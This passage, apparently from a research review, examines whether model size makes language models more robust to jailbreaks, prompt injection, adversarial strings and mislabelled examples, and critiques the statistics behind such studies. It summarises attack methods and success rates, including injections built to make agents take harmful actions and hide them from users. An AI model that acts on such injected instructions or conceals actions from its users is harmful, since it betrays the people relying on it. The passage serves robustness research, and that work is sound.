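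Gemma mostly shows inverse scaling, but its smallest model ranked documents much worse than a keyword search even without an attack, so its low figures probably reflect poor ranking ability. For Qwen3, the trend in the second column depends heavily on which model the comparison starts from. Robustness seems to collapse with size if the 0.6-billion-parameter model is left out, but including it shows a sharp improvement first. Model design also matters. Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model with 3 billion parameters and a different architecture, ranked documents about as well as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, but the two attacks reversed only 4.4% and 3.0% of its choices.

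Commercial models do not follow a consistent trend either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, success rates were 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus, the most capable. Across all the models, the correlation between success rate and a measure of scientific reasoning was weak (−0.31, *p* = 0.3). *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, found the opposite order among OpenAI's models, with success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The newer GPT-5.4 was in between, at 12.6%.

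Even recent models remain vulnerable in some settings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested injected instructions on agents that control robots, including ones built on GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Terra. The instructions succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. These rates are not comparable with those from the competition, because people there submitted many failed attempts and an attack usually had to stay hidden.

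Reasoning before answering is another form of scale, and its effects are mixed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning generally helped models resist instructions in the data when the prompt explicitly said to ignore them. In Su and colleagues' tests, reasoning helped the Qwen3 models that use only some of their parameters for each token, but hurt the others. Attackers can also target the reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest model in each family was best at resisting an inserted jailbreak written to look like the model's own thoughts.

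### How far a trend extends

A trend can be real over the range tested and still give a bad forecast. On Prompt Injection, PaLM's loss rose from 1.8 to 2.2 between 8 and 62 billion parameters, while training compute increased about eightfold. Extending that trend gives a loss of about 2.6 for the 540-billion-parameter model, but its actual loss was 1.7, lower than that of either smaller model. Someone who had tested only models below 10²¹ FLOPs would have seen performance improve and made the opposite mistake of expecting the improvement to continue.

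Using a continuous metric or testing more models within the same range does not prevent such errors. Data from several model families help only if some of the models are beyond the turning point. Measuring the competing abilities separately would help more. If models already follow almost every injected command when the user gives it, *d* has little room to rise, and further changes in robustness will depend mainly on *h*.

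Training can change *h* without changing model size. Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 examples, rewarding it for doing the task and ignoring the stray notes. Its average pass rate rose from 59% to 69%, slightly above that of the 0.6-billion-parameter model without this training. The size at which robustness starts to recover, if it does, may therefore depend on how developers train their models, and a turning point found in one model family may not apply to another.

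## Experiments that train different sizes by the same recipe

The most direct way to check a reported trend is to train models of different sizes by the same recipe. At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues made an early attempt in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

### Four assistants at three sizes

They trained language models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and turned each into four chat assistants. The plain assistant had one example conversation in its prompt and no safety measure. The prompted assistant had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The other two relied on a preference model, a language model trained to predict which of two responses people would judge less harmful. In rejection sampling, the assistant wrote 16 responses and the preference model picked the two least harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback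 (RLHF), training adjusted the assistant to write responses that the preference model scored highly.

Crowdworkers then made 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses, without knowing which assistant they were talking to. They rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored the worst response in each conversation.

Harmlessness scores clearly improved with size only for the RLHF assistants. The scores of the other three types stayed flat, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend for any of the four types.

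The RLHF trend is weak evidence that size helps, because RLHF trains the assistant to maximise the same kind of score that measured its robustness. Larger models may only have become better at satisfying the preference model. Rejection sampling also selects for that score and showed no trend, but it was the hardest type to attack at every size, which left less room to improve. The workers' ratings don't depend on that score, but they are noisy. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among all the raters was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a real trend could have gone unnoticed.

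The recipe also changed with size in one respect. Ganguli and colleagues paired each assistant with a preference model of its own size, so the 52-billion-parameter assistant learned from a larger preference model than the others. Chance could also explain the trend. If luck alone determined robustness, it would rise with size across three models one time in six, and at least one of four model types would show that pattern about half the time.

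### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues tested many more sizes, mostly using classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing text. They made a classifier from each of the ten models in Pythia, a research family trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, and from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every classifier for three passes over 20,000 examples at the same learning rate.

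The models were tested on six tasks. Two used ordinary text: in Spam, the models judged whether an email was spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review was positive. In Helpful, they chose the more helpful of two conversations, and in Harmless, the more harmless. In PasswordMatch, they judged whether two passwords were the same, and in WordLength, which of two words was longer. Each attack added a short string to the input. One tried random strings, another used the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, and a third built it up token by token without gradients.

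An attack succeeded if it turned a correct label into a wrong one, so the results do not depend on a judge. Small models could also do some of the tasks well, with the smallest Pythia classifier labelling at least 98% of emails and 86% of reviews correctly before any attack. Accuracy before the attack matters because a model that is bad at a task can look vulnerable to attack. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which put mislabelled examples into the prompts of 21 released models, found almost no robustness in models with less than 70% accuracy when the examples were labelled correctly.

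The effect of size on Pythia's robustness to the gradient attack depended on the task. On IMDB, the median attack success rate (ASR) fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On Spam, the median ASR was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. The attack ran for ten steps on both IMDB and Spam, so a difference in attack strength does not explain why their trends differ. It ran for only two steps on WordLength, to keep the ASR away from 0% and 100%.

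Robustness differed less between sizes in Qwen2.5. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam. The range of sizes was narrower, and Howe and colleagues also suspect that Qwen's training data, much of it written by larger models, made models of different sizes more alike.

The dependence on task remains on a log-odds scale. Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the ASR, *ρ*, to the attacker's compute, *κ*:

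log₁₀(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)) = *a* · log₁₀ *κ* + *b*

A smaller *a* means extra compute helps the attacker less. When success is rare, doubling the ASR takes about twice the compute if *a* is 1 and four times the compute if *a* is 0.5. For the gradient attack on Pythia, *a* generally fell with size on four tasks but hardly changed with size on PasswordMatch and WordLength. For the token-by-token attack on Spam, *a* rose with size in both families. Distortion from the percentage scale therefore cannot fully explain why the tasks disagree.

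### The steady trend in safety-trained models

Howe and colleagues highlight only one task, the seventh, in which robustness improved with each increase in model size. In this task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Unlike the classifiers, these models had received safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe that larger models learned more from it.

That is plausible, but this is the least controlled of their comparisons. Alibaba has not published the full recipe, so outsiders cannot check whether every size received the same safety training. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 56% of the requests, compared with 98% for the largest. The attacks were scored only on requests that a model had first refused, so the models were scored on different sets of requests. A direct test would be to give Pythia or another open family the same refusal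 training at every size and attack the models before and after that training.

### Training against attacks

Howe and colleagues ran a version of that test on classifiers, using adversarial training, which teaches a model to label attacked examples correctly. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

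Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach a given attack success rate. They kept any initial robustness advantage but did not increase it.

These two findings suggest that larger models are more efficient partly because they start with a lower ASR. Suppose each round lowers the log-odds of a successful attack by 1 for every model, and the target is an ASR of 5%. A small model that starts at 98% needs seven rounds, and a large one that starts at 80% needs five. The large model needs fewer examples even though each round improves both models equally.

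Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, found a similar effect with a different kind of training, in which Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters learned to choose true answers over common misconceptions. A model ten times larger needed about an eighth as many examples to get false answers down to 10%, but more than a third as many to halve its own initial rate. Larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, which made the 10% target easier for them to reach.

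Howe and colleagues also gave larger models fewer rounds of adversarial training, to spend similar amounts of compute on each model. They strengthened the training attack from 8 steps to 64 over each run, so the attacks on larger models became strong much sooner. The last column follows from their formula for the schedule.

| Pythia model | Rounds in total | Attack steps in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
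| 14 million | 60 | 13 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 43 |
| 12 billion | 5 | 64 |

After five rounds, the models have seen the same number of examples, but the largest has trained on much stronger attacks. This may explain some of its apparent efficiency.

In a preregistered reanalysis of the published data for Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale estimates how the resources needed to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) on Spam to 10% change with model size. All 16 runs reached the target. The fitted exponents imply the following changes for a model ten times larger.

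| Measure of cost | Change for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 0.38 times as many |
| Compute for adversarial training | 4.0 times as much |
| That compute as a share of pretraining | 0.40 times as large |

The same runs therefore favour large models on two measures and small models on the third. In the fit, compute grows as *N*^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Canale warns that the changing schedule probably made small models appear to need more compute to train. If so, the true exponent is higher. Only the four smallest models had the same schedule, and their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out the suspected bias, though it does not support it.

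The benefit of size also depended on the attack used for testing. After training against strings at the end of the input, larger Pythia models resisted strings nearly at the end better than small ones did, but no model of any size reliably resisted strings at the beginning. When Howe and colleagues trained against random strings and tested with the gradient attack, small models improved more than large ones. They suspect that training against random strings teaches something simple that the large models had already learned.

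### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues also asked how much more compute an attacker needs when the defender does more adversarial training. For each Pythia model on Spam, they compared the compute used for adversarial training (*D*) with the compute an attacker needs per input to reach a 2% attack success rate (*A*). On logarithmic axes, the relationship is roughly a line with slope *s*, so *A* is roughly proportional to *D*^*s*.

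The slope was below 1 at every size, so at any fixed size the attacker could keep up by increasing compute more slowly than the defender. With a slope of 0.7, for example, if the defender doubled its compute, the attacker would need only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as much as before.

Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, however. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. To see what must continue, divide both sides by the number of parameters *N*:

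*A*/*N* = *c*(*N*) · (*D*/*N*)^*s*

One attack step and one training example each take compute roughly proportional to *N*, so *A*/*N* reflects the number of attack steps and *D*/*N* the amount of training. If *c* stays constant, a model ten times larger with the same amount of training takes ten times as much compute both to defend and to attack, so neither side gains an advantage. The forecast holds only if *c* keeps rising, which means that attacking larger models must take more steps after the same amount of training.

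Pythia classifiers on the Spam task fit that condition within the tested range. Other families may not, because before adversarial training, attacks on Qwen2.5 classifiers took similar numbers of steps at every size. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attacker used an unfamiliar attack. The predicted advantage would appear only in models larger than any tested, so it is an extrapolation from one kind of classifier.

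The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain a larger model, which *D* does not include. In Canale's reanalysis, adversarial training took about 0.03% to 0.3% of the compute used for pretraining. A defender who trained a larger model just to make it more robust would therefore use almost all of the compute on pretraining. The omission matters less to a developer who wants the larger model anyway.

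### How much varies between runs

For the classifiers, Howe and colleagues trained at least three versions of each size with different random seeds and plotted the median, with a band from the lowest to the highest result. With three runs, the band has a 25% chance of missing the true median, because all three results can fall on the same side of it. Across ten sizes, two or three bands would miss on average. With five runs per size, each band would have about a 6% chance of missing.

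The rise in ASR on Spam is weak evidence that size makes spam filters less robust. Ten sizes form 45 pairs, and Howe and colleagues picked out one in which the larger model did worse. That pair does show that robustness does not reliably improve with size.

More seeds of this kind would not capture all the variation, because every run at a given size started from the same pretrained model. If that model is unusual, as Chang and colleagues' results suggest it can be, all three runs could be off in the same direction and agree closely on a wrong value. A median of three runs also hides how often training fails, which matters because Zhao and colleagues found that some runs succeed and others fail.

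In Canale's reanalysis, a typical run's cost differed from the fitted trend by a factor of about 1.8. Under the same fit, a 2.7-fold change in model size changes the cost by as much, so a comparison between neighbouring sizes could easily rank them in the wrong order. Canale calculates that an experiment with five to eight sizes must measure the cost at each size to within about 11% to 19% to estimate the exponent to within 0.1.

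A single run can also create an apparent reversal at the top of the range. Canale trained Qwen2.5 models to stop agreeing with whatever view the user had stated (sycophancy). The number of examples needed fell between 7 and 32 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 72 billion, where there was only one run. Two more runs at that size needed 128 to 256 examples, about the same as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so the rise came from one seed. The largest models are the most expensive to train and usually get the fewest runs, although forecasts depend on them most.

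### Reward models trained on the same preferences

A reward model scores another model's answers during training, as the preference model did for the RLHF assistants. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The developers of the series trained it on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers.

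The attacks had up to 512 steps to edit a worse answer so that it scored higher than the better one. They made simple typing and word-order changes, swaps guided by gradients, or swaps to words that fit the context. A separate test inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted any increase in score as a success. All three models were tested on the same 100 prompts, which they had all scored correctly beforehand.

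| Attack success rate | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Context-guided swaps | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the most robust to all three kinds of editing, and inserted sentences fooled the largest model most often. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness does not necessarily improve with size or general performance.

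That describes these models correctly, but their base models come from two releases. The two smaller reward models started from Meta's Llama 3.2, and the largest from Llama 3.1. Between 1 and 3 billion parameters, within one release, the ASR fell on every editing attack and barely changed for inserted sentences. Both unfavourable changes appear between 3 and 8 billion, where the release changes along with the size. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of size, even though the models share preference data. With only one model per size, chance could also explain the pattern.

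Even when two sizes are trained by the same recipe, a weak attack can still distort the comparison. Tamber and colleagues trained a search model to resist simple edits and compared it with an ordinary version of the same size. Under a limited search for successful edits, the ASR was 72% for the ordinary model and 9% for the trained one. Under a more thorough search, it was almost 100% and 78%. The limited search exaggerated the gap between these models, and it could do the same for two sizes trained alike.

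### What "the same recipe" can mean

Researchers can train models of different sizes by "the same recipe" in several ways. The table shows three ways to match a model with 10 billion parameters to one with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Pretraining compute is again taken as 6 · *N* · *D*, where *D* is now the number of text tokens.

| What the two models share | Text for the larger model | Compute for the larger model |
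|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 100 billion tokens | 10 times as much |
| Text per parameter | 1,000 billion tokens | 100 times as much |
| Total compute | 10 billion tokens | The same |

The first option also equalises compute per parameter, which is 6 · *D*. Pythia follows this option, so its smallest model was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter and its largest on 25. The experiment cannot show how the larger models would behave with more training text. Qwen2.5 may not follow any of the three options. Howe and colleagues estimate, from what Alibaba disclosed about the previous generation, that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion.

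The same hyperparameters may not suit every model size equally well. Howe and colleagues used one learning rate for all their classifiers, whereas Tamber and colleagues chose lower rates for larger models in their own training runs. Canale used identical settings for models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights, which amounted to almost 2% of the smallest model but 0.3% of the largest. The smallest model lost general knowledge during training and met the targets for truthfulness and for avoiding power-seeking answers in only one of six runs. Gentler settings might have worked better for it, in which case the fixed settings exaggerated the benefit of size.

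Tuning the settings separately for each size would show the best each model can do, but the recipes would then differ. Using the same settings for every size better shows what happens when a developer applies one procedure to a whole model family.

How to match safety training across model sizes also depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. Using equal numbers of examples suits a developer who has a single set of attack examples to use on every model, and using equal compute suits a developer with a fixed compute budget for safety. If the safety budget instead grows in proportion to pretraining compute, the comparison favours the larger classifiers.

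## Comparisons of released models within and across families

Few research groups can afford to pretrain large models with a matched recipe, so most evidence about size comes from released models. These comparisons cover more models, and much larger ones, than the training experiments do, but the models differ in many ways besides size.

### How pooling can reverse a trend

Suppose an evaluator tests six models from two developers and gets these invented results.

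| Family | Parameters | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 60% |
| A | 3 billion | 62% |
| A | 7 billion | 64% |
| B | 8 billion | 20% |
| B | 30 billion | 22% |
| B | 70 billion | 24% |

In a straight-line fit to all six points, with size on a logarithmic scale, ASR falls by about 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Within each family, however, ASR rises with size. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because family B's models are larger and their developer trains them to refuse more reliably.

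A family fixed effect removes the difference between developers. To apply it, subtract each family's average ASR from its models' ASRs, do the same with the logarithm of size, and fit one line to what remains. In this example the line rises by 4.4 points per tenfold increase in size. The line through the two family averages falls by 41.3 points, and the pooled slope is a weighted average of the two:

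0.366 × 4.4 + 0.634 × (−41.3) = −24.6

The weights are the shares of the variation in log size within and between families. When developers specialise in different size ranges, most of the variation is between families, so the pooled slope mainly reflects differences between developers. A family with only one model adds nothing to the within-family slope, because subtracting the family mean leaves zero.

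### Why more prompts do not replace more models

A larger set of prompts measures each model's ASR more precisely. But a size trend is a statement about models, so its sample size is the number of models. If models of the same size differ for other reasons with a standard deviation of *σ*, the scatter around the trend has a variance of about

*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *p* is the ASR and *n* the number of prompts. With a *σ* of 10 points and an ASR of 50%, the standard deviation is 11.2 points with 100 prompts and 10.0 points with 10,000. A hundred times as many prompts reduces the scatter by only a tenth.

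Fitting a baseline for each family also leaves fewer degrees of freedom for judging how reliable the slope is. With *M* models in *F* families, *M* − *F* − 1 remain. The invented example has three, so its slope would have to be at least 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2 in a large sample.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* collected 1,750 responses from seven models. The rank correlation between model size and attack success rate is −0.64, which is not significant with seven models but would have been with eleven. Controlling for family is hardly possible, since only the three Llama models share a developer and each comes from a different release.

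The correlation also depends on what counts as a success. The figure of −0.64 counts responses that the judge labelled fully or partly harmful. A search for refusal phrases gives almost the same correlation, −0.63, but moves the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from second most robust to least robust, partly because the search missed 49 of that model's refusals that contained curly apostrophes. If only fully harmful responses count, the correlation becomes +0.32, and larger models look slightly less robust. That figure is even less reliable because fully harmful responses were rare: Llama 3.1 gave only one in 250. The judge was Phi-4, which was also the largest of the seven models tested.

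### What siblings show

HarmBench (2024) is the best-known evidence against a size effect. Using four attack methods, Mazeika and colleagues found that attack success rates hardly changed with size within six model families but differed widely between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size, contrary to what earlier work at Anthropic had suggested.

Another of their results points the same way. A gradient attack succeeded 31.8% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 30.2% on the 13-billion version, and 5.9% on a 7-billion Mistral model that they had trained against this kind of attack. Nearly doubling the size changed the success rate by less than two percentage points, while the training made a much larger difference. The training helped less against attacks unlike the one it used, so these figures overstate its general benefit.

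HarmBench tested only a few sizes in each family, so its null result does not rule out a moderate effect. Its models are also more than two years old now. Pal found that ASR fell steeply with size in newer families, over a wider range that starts at 0.5 billion parameters rather than 7 billion. In the Llama group, ASR fell from 65.6% at 1 billion parameters to 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion, close to the pattern in Qwen2.5. In a regression on these six models with a separate baseline for each family, ASR falls by 26.5 points per tenfold increase in size (95% interval 18 to 35).

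Pal's trend therefore remains after controlling for model family, but this does not fix the study's other problems. Both of the largest models ran on hosted services. Among the four models that ran locally, the within-family slope is 18 points per tenfold increase in model size. Subtracting all incoherent replies from the ASRs, as in Pal's stress test, shrinks it to about 2 points. Fitting two family baselines and a slope to four models leaves only one degree of freedom, so neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero.

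Other comparisons of related models give mixed results. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on notices to pilots that contained injected instructions. Success rates were between 52.9% and 63.9%, with no pattern by size. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models produced harmful content in response to 73 English prompts. The table shows pairs of related models from the two studies.

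| Test | Smaller model | ASR | Larger model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | gpt-oss, 20 billion | 57.1% | gpt-oss, 120 billion | 56.7% |
| Injected instructions | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63.9% | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 63.2% |
| Harmful content | Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.0% | Llama 3, 70 billion | 8.2% |
| Harmful content | AceGPT, 7 billion | 50.7% | AceGPT, 13 billion | 39.7% |
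| Harmful content | Jais, 13 billion | 17.8% | Jais, 30 billion | 17.8% |

The differences in the injection test are tiny, but each has a margin of error of about 11 points. In the harmful-content test, chance in the choice of prompts could easily explain the AceGPT difference. Chance is less likely to explain the Llama 3 difference, where the count rose from 0 to 6 of 73 (*p* ≈ 0.03). Even that result shows only that the two Llama 3 models differ, not that size made the larger one less safe.

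A trend can also reverse within a family. *JailBound* (2026) tested several series of models and found the highest ASRs at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma, with lower rates for both smaller and larger models in each family. A straight line fitted to such a family could have a slope near zero and hide the peak. If size had no effect on ASR, the highest rate among three sizes would still fall at the middle one a third of the time, and with more sizes it would fall between the smallest and largest more often, so three such peaks are suggestive but not conclusive.

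### The direction can depend on the attack

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions, both on their own and with eleven kinds of jailbreak. The rank correlation between size and average ASR was +0.11, which was not significant. But larger models tended to be easier to break with two of the attacks. The correlation was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which evolves variations of human-written jailbreak texts, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate template with an optimised string. Both remained significant after a correction for the 65 correlations that the study tested.

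These correlations pool all the families, but the pattern for AutoDAN also appears within many of them. Its success rate rose from 0% to 61% between the smallest and largest SmolLM2 models, from 24% to 66% in H2O-Danube3, and from 10% to 50% in PhoneLM, but it fell from 30% to 10% in Llama 3.2.

Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models. The results for the one in the Qwen3 series show how much the choice of attack matters.

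| Qwen3 model | No jailbreak | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| 14 billion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

Larger Qwen3 models were safer against plain requests but much less safe against SimpleAdaptive, while AutoDAN worked best on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average across attacks doesn't show these differences, and a different mix of attacks would have produced a different trend. The other larger model, a 12-billion-parameter StableLM, complied with 19% of plain requests, compared with 61% and 76% for two 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM models. Against AutoDAN, it was the least robust of the three.

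Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models follow elaborate prompts better, so elaborate attacks succeed on them more often. To check this, they had another model rate each response's relevance to the harmful request. The model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant responses, which suggests that they had lost track of the request rather than refused it.

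Models pretrained on more text were more robust to plain requests (a correlation of −0.49 between the amount of text and ASR), but not to SimpleAdaptive (+0.15). These correlations are less certain than they would be for 59 unrelated models, because related models tend to behave alike and seven of the 59 are TinyLlama models.

### Capability as a substitute for size

Some studies use a measure of general ability instead of parameter count. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that does not improve simply because models become more capable. They use the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

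They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics and medical knowledge. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's position along it as its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and the scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher meant safer. They repeated the analysis with training compute in place of the capability score for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

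| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (misleading reasoning questions) | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE (altered language tests) | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger alterations) | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients | −28.4% | −9.2% |

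More capable models did better on the older benchmarks but somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, so whether robustness improves with capability depends on the kind of robustness.

The older benchmarks probably correlate with capability because they score accuracy on altered questions, and a model that cannot answer the ordinary question will usually fail the altered one too. Unaltered GLUE had a 61.7% correlation with capability, close to AdvGLUE's 65.5%, so the alterations did little to separate robustness from general ability.

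The negative correlations for jailbreaks are weaker evidence. With 26 independent models, a rank correlation must reach about 39% to be significant, and only the correlation for jailbreaks written by a language model does. The models are also not independent, and the analysis has no family baselines. Llama 2 7B had a capability score of −1.86, and Mistral 7B had 0.72. But the Llama 2 models were the most robust in HarmBench, and a 7B Mistral model was the least robust of the seven models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. Such differences between developers could produce a negative correlation even if capability had no effect on robustness.

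Capability and size are also different quantities. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored higher on capability than Falcon with 40 billion (1.10 against 0.54). A correlation with capability cannot show what would happen if a developer changed only the number of parameters.

### A continuous metric that measures the wrong thing

*Safetywashing* also warns about continuous metrics. Researchers often use one such metric, the Brier score, to measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

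The reason is that the Brier score contains two quantities. If a model is right with probability *a*(*c*) when its confidence is *c*, the score for its chosen answers is

Brier score = average of (*a*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *a*(*c*) · (1 − *a*(*c*))

The left-hand term is the squared calibration error. The right-hand term depends only on how often the model is right, and above 50% it shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 99% confident but right 90% of the time scores 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score.

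Ren and colleagues consider the Brier score reasonable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but misleading for comparing models of different ability. Replacing a thresholded metric with a continuous one therefore removes one artifact but can introduce another. Usefulness scores such as StrongREJECT's could mislead in the same way.

### Testing the claim that bigger is safer

*Bigger Is Safer* makes one of the most direct claims that size helps. It derives a bound for a simplified single-layer network that learns a task from examples in its prompt. The amount of distortion this network can tolerate grows with the square root of *m*, the width of each attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of the text).

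The study then compared 21 released models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model had to label texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, some of them mislabelled. A model's score is the largest share of mislabelled examples at which its accuracy stays above 70%. The task tests resistance to mislabelled examples rather than to jailbreaks. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 chat models.

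| Qwen2.5 model | Wrong labels tolerated, 4 examples | Wrong labels tolerated, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 37% | 44% |
| 1.5 billion | 40% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 57% | 47% |

Robustness rose with model size up to 3 billion parameters and then fell. It also fell at the largest sizes in two other families, from 30% at 590 million parameters to 20% at 1.3 billion in Cerebras-GPT, and from 31% at 1.4 billion to 22% at 6.9 billion in Pythia. According to its description, the study tested shares of wrong labels only up to 50%, so the figures above that are presumably extrapolations. Once most labels are wrong, a model can stay accurate only by ignoring the examples.

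With four examples, the study reports a power law in which tolerance of wrong labels grows as model size to the power of 0.276, with a nearly perfect fit (*R*² = 0.999). That fit leaves out the 7-billion-parameter model, and the three remaining figures in the table give an exponent of 0.25 and an *R*² of only 0.77. Including the 7-billion-parameter model lowers the exponent to 0.19. With eight examples, including it lowers the exponent from 0.16 to 0.04, which means a model ten times larger would tolerate only about 10% more wrong labels.

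The proposed explanation for the decline is that the 3-billion Qwen model has a larger effective capacity, measured as head width times layers, because it has 36 layers and the 7-billion model has 28. But the 1.5- and 7-billion models are equal by this measure, and with four examples they tolerated 40% and 57% respectively. The larger Cerebras model did worse than the smaller one despite having twice as many layers. The study attributes this to diminishing returns in deep networks, but diminishing returns would explain a small gain, not a loss.

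The trend is very uncertain after controlling for model family. The study's cross-family table lists ten models from three families that were at least 70% accurate with correct labels. Within those families, a tenfold increase in size raises the tolerated share by about 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7 to +27.

Accuracy with correct labels is a much better predictor of robustness, with a correlation of 0.90 across all 21 models. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, because a model that starts at 84% accuracy, like the smallest Qwen, can lose 14 points before it crosses the 70% line, while one that starts at 100% can lose 30. The comparison supports the claim that models that do a task well can withstand more bad examples, but not the more general claim in the paper's title.

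### What siblings do not share

A family fixed effect removes only what all models in a family share. Wang and colleagues note that developers often make small models by distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model may learn refusals from the larger model that it would not have learned from the same data on its own, which would make size look less important. It may also copy ordinary answers better than refusals, which would make size look more important. Models in the same family can also differ in their amount of pretraining text and in their safety training.

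The effect on the regression is easy to calculate. Suppose that safety training *S* also affects ASR:

ASR = *α*(family) + *β* · log *N* + *γ* · *S* + error

If *S* rises by *δ* for each tenfold increase in size, a regression without *S* estimates *β* + *γ* · *δ* instead of *β*. For example, suppose size has no effect of its own, each doubling of the safety data lowers ASR by 10 points, and developers double that data twice for a model ten times larger. The regression then estimates a 20-point fall in ASR per tenfold increase in size in every family. Adding more families would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

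Later training can greatly change robustness at a fixed size. In the study by Wang and colleagues, seven chat versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, had average ASRs from 26% to 59%. A MiniCPM model with 2 billion parameters had an average ASR of 42% after fine-tuning on example answers. The version also trained on preferences between answers, a method developers often use to improve safety, was less robust, with an average of 61%.

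Models in the same family would differ even if their developer used the same data and safety training for all of them, because each size usually has its own pretraining run. In their experiment with 150 small models, Chang and colleagues measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which jailbreak prompts worked. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for runs on different data. Using the same data therefore made models from separate runs only slightly more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them. A jailbreak that works on one model and fails on another in the same family is therefore weak evidence of a size effect.

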